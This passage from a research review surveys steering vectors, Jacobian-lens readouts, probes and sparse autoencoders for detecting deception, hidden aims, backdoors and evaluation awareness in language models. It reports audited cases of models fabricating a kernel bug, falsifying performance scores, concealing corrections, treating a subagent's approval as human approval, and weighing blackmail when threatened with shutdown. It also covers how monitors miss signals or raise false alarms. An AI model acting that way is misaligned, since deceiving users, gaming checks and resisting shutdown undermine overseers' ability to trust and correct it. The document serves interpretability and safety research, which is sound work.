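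Steering towards the script made the model choose violent actions more often in some simulated scenarios and in text adventure games. The model also gave more false answers to questions it could answer correctly, and scored higher on Machiavellian traits. Steering towards the human mostly had the opposite effect, but early results suggested that it also made the model more sycophantic. There were exceptions in both directions. For example, steering towards the script slightly improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario and reduced deception in the games.

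The authors then read the vector with the Jacobian lens. The script end gave tokens related to code formatting, computers and robots, and the human end gave words like "thoughtful" and "warmly". A language model shown these tokens predicted the behavioural results no more accurately than when it was shown a description of the prompt pairs. The lens had identified what the vector was about, but this did not help predict the effects of steering with it. This was one informal test on one vector, so it is weak evidence about how often lens readings would help.

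A commenter pointed out that the prompts also varied whether the grader would reward a correct answer or overall quality. The commenter rebuilt the vector from prompts that varied the two factors independently. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the correctness direction and 0.66 to the script-versus-human direction. Its similarity to a direction for ruthless rather than ethical behaviour was only 0.02.

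That last figure may explain why the tokens didn't help. The vector contained almost nothing that resembled bad behaviour, so comparing it with a known direction for ruthlessness wouldn't have revealed a problem either. In general, similarity between vectors is a weak predictor of spillover. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj found a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the similarity of two behaviours' vectors and the effect that steering one had on the other.

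The commenter also removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each separately. Changing the push along the correctness part from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of leaking confidential information in a simulation from 50% to 92%. Steering along the script-versus-human part left this rate at 72% for both pushes but increased reward hacking (exploiting the grading criteria at the expense of a good answer).

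The leaking rates, though, are sensitive even to a random vector, which at a strength of 0.3 produced a rate of 94% when subtracted and 48% when added. The random vector hardly affected reward hacking, truthfulness or personality scores, so the evidence for spillover into those is stronger than the evidence for spillover into leaking.

### New prompts

Steering can fail or backfire on some prompts even when it helps on average. In the Qwen experiment, the mean difference shifted at least seven of the 128 test questions in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering affected nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

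Recorded activations can help predict when steering will be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviour datasets on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and found that steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between paired examples pointed in similar directions. It measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector.

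The differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) score 0.93 on this measure. The differences (2, 5), (2, 0) and (2, −5) have the same mean, so they would produce the same steering vector, but they score only 0.58 because that vector describes the individual pairs poorly. The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour badly. Rewording the prompts didn't solve this. Seven prompt styles gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and datasets that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others.

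High agreement among the pairs also makes shuffled vectors line up with the original. The vectors for behaviours that can be steered most reliably may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from shuffled controls, unless the researcher flips exactly half of the pairs.

The thesis's second predictor, class separation along the vector, can mislead, as it did for the invented entities. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that a direction that separates two classes very well may induce the opposite behaviour when used for steering. A team can use either measure to reject unpromising vectors early, but must still run a steering test before relying on those that remain.

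Effects usually shrink on new topics. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other topic. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the other topic.

Steering can also make answers worse when the prompts differ from the examples used to build the vectors. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The answers often expressed the target concept as well as before, but they were less relevant and less fluent, which a test for the concept alone would have missed.

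### The missing tests of token-anchored vectors

Researchers have run almost no equivalent tests on token-anchored directions. Raj, Xu and Sun, and Siu and colleagues used only data-derived vectors, and Yang and colleagues included no vectors built from the unembedding matrix or the Jacobian lens. Data-derived vectors therefore look worse partly because researchers have tested them more.

The answer-letter study is a rare exception. It included the difference between two letters' unembedding rows and an average gradient of the gap between their scores. The gradient vector is close to a J-lens contrast computed on the task's own prompts. At equal vector length, the effect on the letters, measured in probability, was 0.152 for the unembedding difference, 0.215 for the mean difference and 0.417 for the gradient vector. All three vectors promoted the original letter more than the intended meaning.

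This hardly counts against token-anchored directions, because the researchers built both vectors from the letters. A fairer test would use the words "expected" and "taboo", then check whether the vectors still worked after the letters changed.

A few other experiments provide partial evidence on specificity and side effects. In the tool-choice experiment, Wu and colleagues compared token vectors with a random vector of the same length, and Galeone and colleagues tested their code-fence vector against both random directions and contrasts between irrelevant tokens. These comparisons control for disturbance but provide little evidence about spillover. Murphy and Brostow's experiment on 300 words resembles a competing-target test, because most J-lens vectors made their own word more likely than any of 1,499 alternatives. But promoting the right word is much easier than producing the right behaviour.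 Removing the J-space damaged several abilities, but that edit deletes many vectors at once, so it can't show what side effects steering with one of them would have.

Token-anchored vectors may have side effects too, because tokens with similar J-lens vectors rise together and a word such as "duty" also appears in contexts unrelated to Kant. However, a contrast between "duty" and "welfare" doesn't start from an instruction to apply an ethical framework, so it might avoid the shared part that made Xu and Sun's vectors interchangeable. It might also only make the model use the word "duty" more often. Xu and Sun's scoring could distinguish these outcomes, because responses earn credit for applying a framework but not for naming it.

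## Detection tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can score a detector only on cases where they know the right answer. They can look up whether a statement is true, but not whether a model recognized a question as a test or meant to mislead someone. Asking the model adds a question to its input, which may change what it recognizes. A prompt's origin doesn't show whether the model recognized a test either, because a model can treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and ordinary users sometimes write prompts that look like tests.

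Model organisms solve part of this problem because researchers train the flaw into the model and so know it is there. The label usually applies to the whole model, so a test might compare a copy that has a hidden aim with one that doesn't. A detector that tells the copies apart could help a team screen a new model before release. Catching individual deceptive answers is harder because the detector must separate them from honest answers by the same model, and testing it requires a label for every answer.

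### Deception words on ordinary coding prompts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on a model that had learned reward hacking. Its training began with synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning on real coding tasks then taught it to cheat, and it became misaligned in other ways too. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in chats but not in its work as a coding agent.

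The researchers compared a clean baseline with checkpoints saved after each of these three stages. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts. In half of them, the user asked for a function for their own system, and the other half included a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at the start of each answer.

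One prompt was a request for a program to check credit-card numbers. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts from the other three checkpoints contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". This contrast held across the 40 prompts. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the answer to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. No checkpoint showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding.

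The deception words appeared after training on the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. They may therefore reflect an association between coding and texts about cheating, rather than a decision to cheat. They also appeared when the model had no test to cheat on. The result supports using the lens to flag a suspicious model, but doesn't show that it can pick out a deceptive answer.

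The second organism catered to supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of the organism's answers. Both words appeared consistently, even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and most often on prompts related to one of the biases. Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim, or when they applied the logit lens to the organism at the same positions.

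Nanda found this second result much more impressive than the first. He expects broad misalignment to be easy to detect, whereas many researchers had taken a while to uncover the hidden aim. But the team knew the aim when it chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Neither experiment compared the lens with a probe.

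### A test against word counts

A forum comment on Nanda's review reports an informal test of the lens on individual cases. The commenter pre-registered the method and the criterion for success. The test used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model organism that silently followed hints in its prompts.

The lens reached an AUROC of 0.746 on new data. A classifier based only on word frequencies reached 0.690, and the lens didn't beat it by the pre-registered margin. On control inputs without hints, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter describes this as chance performance, although the whole interval lies above 0.5.

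This is one unpublished test on one organism, but it shows why a detector needs a text-only baseline. If reading the transcript works as well as reading the activations, a team gains little from access to the activations. AxBench also showed the need for this baseline when a word counter came close to its best detectors.

### Deception probes on agent transcripts

The agents in *AgentDecept*, such as the one that invented a return label, provide a test for data-derived detectors. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for three kinds of deception: falsification, concealment and evasive wording. They replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and read its activations at layer 27.

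On real transcripts from Google's Gemini, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of the positive examples at the 2% threshold. Most of those examples involved falsification, so the test is weaker evidence about the other two kinds.

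The false-positive rate is for single turns. If a team raised an alarm whenever any turn crossed the threshold, longer tasks would be more likely to trigger a false alarm. At the 2% threshold, a harmless 20-turn transcript would trigger one 33% of the time, assuming errors on different turns are independent.

Gemini wrote these transcripts, but the activations came from GLM, so the probe can't have detected Gemini's intentions directly. It detected GLM's representation of deception in the transcripts it read, including any differences in wording. This may be enough for a useful monitor, and it works without access to the acting model's activations. But it isn't evidence that a probe can find deception that leaves no sign in the text.

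Researchers can use SAE features to look for deception without training a probe, but *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception failed on clear cases of strategic lying. Some feature patterns did separate the model's responses in an insider-trading scenario, where it could make an illegal trade, find one without making it, or refuse.

### SAE features against plain probes

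Researchers can use labelled datasets to test whether SAE features help when a team trains a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no datasets, which asked questions such as whether a sentence expresses happiness or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained some probes on Gemma 2-9B's activations and others on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

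To avoid crediting SAEs for wins due to chance, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then tested it on new data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. They tested the probes with as few as two training examples, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, and with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE features might have been expected to help more in these conditions, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn noise.

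They also generally did worse than plain logistic regression on shifted data. For eight datasets, the researchers trained on the original examples and tested on altered ones, such as examples in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The lower performance was partly due to irrelevant features. For example, the features in a probe for the phrase "living room" included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another.

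In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team report the same result for a safety task. They trained detectors for harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes, which worked so well that the team suggested using them for monitoring that uses little compute. The comparison slightly favoured the probes, because the team had used SAE features to find misleading cues in the dataset and removed those cues before training.

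These failures may occur because SAEs miss many of the concepts a model uses. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts.

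The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes how much can be learned about SAEs from the probe comparisons. He argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones to include. The improvement from pruning the "living room" probe gives this argument some support. But the plain probe is still the better choice for a team that already has labelled examples and only wants a classifier.

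### Word lists and probes on the same model

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) directly compared the Jacobian lens with probes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol but stop mentioning tests in its reasoning, and the symbol then served as the label for each prompt.

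Telling the organism that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol's rate to below 1% on every dataset. Without that statement, the symbol appeared in almost all answers to multiple-choice exam questions but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The label therefore mainly reflects whether the model detected an exam-like format, and is weak evidence of whether it suspected the purpose of a request.

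Donnelly and colleagues built every detector on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. The lens detector compared the total probability of words related to evaluation with that of words related to deployment. The best probe used the difference in mean activations between reasoning that mentioned a test and reasoning that didn't. They also tested activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows AUROCs just before the model organism began to reason.

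| Test set | Jacobian lens | Probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens has the highest median, but none of the three methods is reliable, and all scored close to chance on Triggers. The BBH scores mean little because every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the lens, 0.527 for the probe and 0.562 for the oracle. The table also favors the lens over the probe, because it shows the best of 22 lens readouts but the best of only ten probes.

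Four other probes were mean differences between prompts that openly described an evaluation and prompts that described normal use. Their medians were between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four scored below 0.5 on WildChat. Yet one of them was the best vector for steering, another case of a poor detector that steers well. Adding it raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way cut the rate on WildChat from 15% to 1%.

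The lens had a clearer advantage in a smaller test of hidden knowledge. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) took 29 questions that Minerva-7B had answered wrongly and looked for the correct answer in the model's activations. The lens found it in 25 cases, while a linear probe restricted to the same range of layers found it in 14. The probe found 18 at its best layer, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.118). The probe also gave false positives on four or five of 20 controls, depending on the layer.

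### What a team must know in advance

A Jacobian lens needs no examples of misbehaviour, but a detector built on it needs a list of words, and a poor list can cancel that advantage. In the test by Donnelly and colleagues, a readout taken from Anthropic had a median of 0.531, while the longer lists reached 0.717. That gap is larger than the gap between the lens and the best probe. A team without labelled cases wouldn't have known which list to use.

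Some lens detectors use labels openly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) looks for prompt injections with six words, including "fake", "injection" and "fraud", plus a wider set of related concepts. Its final score comes from a logistic regression trained separately for each model on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, so the detector is in effect a probe whose inputs are lens readings. It also uses words from the model's response, so it can't always flag an injection before the model starts to answer.

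Labels may be impossible to get for the cases that matter most. Marks gives the example of one model that gives its own best answer and another that gives the answer the person believes is right. The two models respond identically whenever those answers match, and people can't correctly label the cases where they differ if they don't know the right answer themselves. A probe trained on such data could learn either mechanism. Word lists don't fully avoid the problem, because someone must still check that the words track the intended mechanism.

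Unforeseen misbehaviour is even harder to detect, because nobody has written a word list or collected examples for it. The lens's full ranked list is more useful here than a score, because a reader can notice a word that nobody was looking for. SAE features can help in a similar way, as when they revealed the misleading cues in Google DeepMind's dataset.

A team that has a model from before and after fine-tuning can also search for what changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each layer, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, found the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and translated these into tokens. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

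This combines the two families, since the directions come from the model's weights or activations and the lens translates them into words. The method needs no examples of the trigger or the behaviour. With the J++-lens, a Jacobian lens refined to give less weight to noisy contexts, a word naming the backdoor was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens helped less because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The scoring also depends on knowing the target word in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to recognize it in the lists. Every method Petrowitsch and colleagues tested failed on some backdoors, so a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

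### Auditors with three tools

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested whether such tools help an auditor that doesn't know the answer. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The auditor, another language model, investigated 163 of these trained models.

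The auditor first saw ten answers that showed the bias. It then had 15 turns to question the organism and describe the bias, and a judge rated the description from 1 to 5. In some runs, the auditor could also use a tool for two turns: readouts from the Jacobian lens, labelled SAE features, or answers the organism gave while a data-derived "honesty" vector steered it.

All three tools helped uncover the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the auditor's score on age bias by 0.21. The more often the model organism's written reasoning mentioned the bias, the better an auditor without tools did, with a rank correlation of 0.79. An auditor therefore has good reason to question the model and read its reasoning before examining its activations.

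### Does training leave traces that are too easy to find?

Fine-tuning may make a model organism's secret unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the differences in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original can reveal the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these differences could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. This probably happens because all the training samples share a concept, so the model learns to keep that concept active all the time. Varying the samples mostly removed the trace.

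This is a serious problem for the claim that the lens can find hidden aims. If a model represents "reward" and "bias" while multiplying 17 by 23, its training seems to have left a trace that is present whatever the prompt. A real model might acquire a hidden aim from a small part of a varied training process, and then those words might not appear on unrelated prompts.

A constant trace can distinguish one model from another, but not one answer from another by the same model, because it is present in all of them. This fits the results so far. The lens clearly separated both of Anthropic's organisms from their baselines, while the tests on individual cases gave AUROCs of 0.746 and 0.717. The tests also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

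A better control is a model that had nearly the same training but didn't learn the bad behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were not evidence of a backdoor. For example, the method that searched for trigger words ranked them just as high in the harmless controls, so it had found words the model had learned to recognise, not the trigger's effect on behaviour. For the reward-hacking organism, the equivalent control would be a model that was trained on similar documents about cheating but doesn't cheat. Anthropic's clean baseline wasn't trained on any such documents.

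Training can also damage an organism and make it unnaturally hard to read, though the effect on a given tool is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 published organisms with harmless quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among their own organisms, the Jacobian lens revealed more about racial bias in those that had kept more medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in those that had kept more chat quality.

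Wang and colleagues' medical organisms also provide some evidence against the objection. They checked the organisms for constant traces by comparing their activations with the original model's on 10,000 ordinary web passages. Without added chat data, the organisms from every training method scored at least 0.989, where 1 means no detectable trace. The tools still helped the auditor find the racial bias, so their usefulness there probably didn't depend on a constant trace, although the auditor started with ten examples of biased answers.

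## Case reports from audits of production models

Unlike model organisms, production models have no planted flaw, so an auditor usually has nothing to check a suspicious reading against. Most published evidence on these models therefore consists of case reports, in which researchers pick a transcript where the model behaved oddly and describe what they found in its activations.

A case report can show that a signal exists and suggest an explanation nobody had considered, but it can't show how often the signal is misleading. For example, even if the word "fake" appears in the J-lens whenever a model invents something, it might also appear in one out of ten ordinary transcripts. An auditor who reads only the strange transcripts would miss this.

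### The blackmail scenario

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario from earlier safety research. The model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers examined the lens's output while the model was still processing the prompt.

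| Part of the prompt | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black", "compromise", "scandal" |
| End of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| Shutdown announcement | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "preservation" |
| Time showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
| Last position before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

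The researchers conclude that the model noticed the opportunity for blackmail, treated the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considered coercion. The words fit that account, but they would also fit a model that had only recognized the plot of a thriller. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. A monitor that alerted on "leverage" and "murder" would probably have flagged many runs in which the model went on to refuse.

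The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognized the situation as artificial.

### Removing the words for a test

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether this recognition was restraining the model's behavior. They listed 28 tokens that clearly referred to an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", and that had appeared among the lens's top 20 somewhere in the six prompts. They ablated the J-lens vectors of these tokens at every position, in the layers from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output, and ran each prompt 30 times.

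After the ablation, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%). If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half would be about 1 in 10,000. The model still refused in most of the ablated runs, saying that blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

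Nanda's doubt about steering experiments with long written responses applies here. The ablation may have changed the model's behaviour only by keeping it from writing "this is a test", even if its internal recognition of the test was unchanged.

Nanda suspects that banning the 28 tokens from the output would also have greatly reduced statements about being tested. This is plausible, because removing J-lens vectors in the later layers acts almost directly on the output.

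The unablated runs provide some evidence against his explanation, as he acknowledges. In 29% of them, about 52 runs, the model never said it was being tested, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of those either. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail at the rate seen under ablation, one would expect about four attempts in 52 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This comparison is rough, because these runs may have come mostly from the prompts where the model was least inclined to attempt blackmail.

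A third possibility is that the ablation damaged the model's judgement in general. The researchers compared it only with no ablation, so they can't rule this out. Ablating 28 unrelated J-lens vectors in the same layers would test for general damage. Banning the tokens from the output without editing any activations would test Nanda's explanation.

A related experiment suppressed an SAE feature whose direction, when read through the J-lens, gave the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The texts that activated the feature most were technical passages, on topics such as neutron capture by bismuth-209, and someone labelling it from these texts might have called it "technical exposition". The passages included hoaxes and April Fools' papers, and the feature was also active on the blackmail prompt. Suppressing it reduced statements about being tested from 28 of 50 runs to 10 of 50, so the effect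 on what the model says doesn't depend on using J-lens vectors. But the same objection applies to this feature, because it promotes the word "fake".

### A prompt injection that the model didn't mention

The J-lens also suggested a new explanation for an incident that Anthropic had already reported. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5, describes what the company called its most concerning single example of deception during the model's training. Testers told the model that it could use a search tool whose results the user wouldn't see, then returned fake results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left this out of its answer, which looked like lying by omission to protect its developer.

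Gurnee and colleagues examined a transcript in which an automated auditor told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. Within the fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection and ignored them. When the user asked whether it had seen them, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure" at the question mark.

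Nanda was very impressed by this case because he wouldn't have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript. Under the new explanation, the model probably had a different motive, but its answer was still dishonest, because it replaced the search results with made-up interpretability progress when it could have told the user that the results looked suspicious. The explanation is still a hypothesis. One could test it by ablating "fake" and "injection" and checking whether the model then reports the scandal.

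### The fabricated bug

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one scenario, the model had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and failed. It then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan. It showed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. "Fake" stayed in the lens while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and trying again to find a real one.

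A monitor would mainly gain time from this signal. The model apparently went on to weigh the fabrication in writing, so a person or program reading the transcript could have caught it slightly later. The lens would add more in cases where the model never writes down what it is doing. Three other scenarios from the same audit gave similar readings:

| What the model did | Words in the lens | When they appeared |
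|---|---|---|
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation" and "realistic" | While typing the false values, and while deciding to make the edit |
| Corrected a tool's wrong output without telling the user | "hiding", then "secret" | Before the tool returned anything, then just after the wrong output |
| Had a subagent approve an action and treated this as human approval | "fake" and "fraud", then "unsafe" | While writing the message, then while taking the action |

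The word "hiding" appeared too early to refer to the correction. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A monitor for this word would have raised an alarm before the model had anything to hide, and might do so in every conversation with the same system prompt. Nanda expects many false positives from using the lens to monitor for hidden deception, but none of these cases provides a false-positive rate.

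### A score for evaluation awareness

To measure evaluation awareness across many transcripts, the researchers reduced the lens to one number:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The unrelated words were common nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers averaged the score over the middle layers. If the two test words have log-probabilities of −6 and −8, which average −7, and the unrelated words average −9, the score is −7 − (−9) = 2.

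This score was compared with a method based on a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into a written description. A language model then judged whether the description treated the situation as a test. Among about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts from Opus 4.6, the NLA method flagged 198 where the model seemed to recognize a test without saying so. The two-word score separated these positions from 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

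That figure measures agreement between two tools, and either could be wrong. Nanda points out that both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary, so they may share some errors. On Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, the best lens readout had a median AUROC of only 0.717. The NLA method flagged only 0.2% of positions, so a monitor with that AUROC would mostly raise false alarms at any practical threshold.

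Three further checks supported the score:

- **Steering.** The researchers used a data-derived vector, computed from pairs of prompts that presented the same content as a test or as an ordinary conversation. Steering towards "test" raised the score on all six sets of evaluations, and steering towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it.
- **Realistic prompts.** Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically clear on eight.
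- **Real use.** Some evaluations scored far above real conversations, including those for blackmail and sycophancy. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored above Anthropic's internal coding sessions and ten scored above its internal chats.

The steering result shows that a token-anchored reading can track a data-derived vector. But the researchers took the score at random positions in the model's responses, so if steering towards "test" made the model write about tests, the lens may have been responding to those words. In the comparison with real use, six of the evaluations scored no higher than ordinary chats. Either the model didn't recognize them as tests or the score failed to detect that it did.

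### Probes for evaluation awareness in open models

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), studied the same question in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They call their detector a probe, but its direction is a mean difference computed from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair has a line such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other has a line such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

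At each model's best layer, the direction separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions did not separate them in the same way. The prompts were labeled only by source, so the direction may partly detect the style of benchmark questions. In the 49-billion-parameter model, the signal at the last token was clear in the earliest layers and then fell to chance, which suggests it reflected wording.

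The models rarely mentioned being tested. On 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark, with three answers per question, a language model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score was also a poor predictor of which answers would show such signs, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than for random directions.

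Heidari and colleagues conclude that internal recognition and stated recognition are partly separate. The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because so few answers mentioned a test. Even in the model with the most such answers, only 6.1% of all answers scored above zero. If each answer counts separately, even a perfect predictor could have reached a rank correlation of only about 0.4.

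Steering had a clearer effect. Adding the evaluation direction raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Subtracting it could lower the scores only slightly, because they were already close to zero. Sonnet 4.5 was better suited to that test because it stated its suspicion in most runs. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether steering changed any harmful behaviour, so the blackmail experiment is still more informative about the effects of evaluation awareness.

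### Giving the readings to an automated auditor

People can't read lens outputs for every token of every transcript, so Gurnee and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent. The agent received six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model represented internally. It could request a reading at any token and had to decide whether each claim was true. A language model then awarded up to ten points per claim, half for the verdict and half for the evidence. The researchers ran this test ten times with each of three tools: the J-lens, SAE features and an NLA.

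The lens auditor did modestly better than the SAE auditor on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well as the NLA auditor on four of the six transcripts. In one of these, the model corrected a rigged calculator without saying so. In another, it repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but kept writing 48.

On the other two transcripts, the lens auditor did much worse than the NLA auditor:

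| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees that even numbers earn a reward, and answers 42 when the user asks for an odd number | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| The model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

One claim about the odd-number transcript was that the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". These words relate to the claim but could also fit several other claims, and the auditor called its evidence suggestive but inconclusive. A reader can't tell from a single token such as "reward" who is rewarding whom, or whether the model approves.

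In the Russian case, the user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early, so the auditor rejected the claim and lost points.

The auditor may have been right, because the researchers took the answers they counted as correct from an earlier NLA study, and they acknowledge that the NLA may be unreliable. Using those answers also favoured the NLA in the test. The J-lens was at a further disadvantage because its instructions told the auditor to trust ideas that appeared in several layers, but the tool returned readings from only one. Every auditor had a tool, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools added to reading the transcripts. Nanda still finds the results exciting, because a J-lens takes much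 less compute to train and use than an NLA.

### What the system cards relied on

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs as tools its auditors used to assess the model. Attribution graphs map how internal features influence one another and the output. Anthropic describes all three as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

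The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, used data-derived directions for several findings. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that part of the card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included cases of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. In another case, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and an SAE feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words in the proposal such as "dishonest". The feature may have been responding to those words, which a person reading the transcript would also have seen.

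The same card reports results from emotion vectors, a kind of direction that *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the card's chapter on model welfare, Anthropic derived its emotion probes from activations on synthetic stories and used them to measure the model's reactions to different tasks and to questions about its own circumstances. Anthropic also used emotion vectors and SAE features to investigate episodes in which the model seemed to cheat out of distress.

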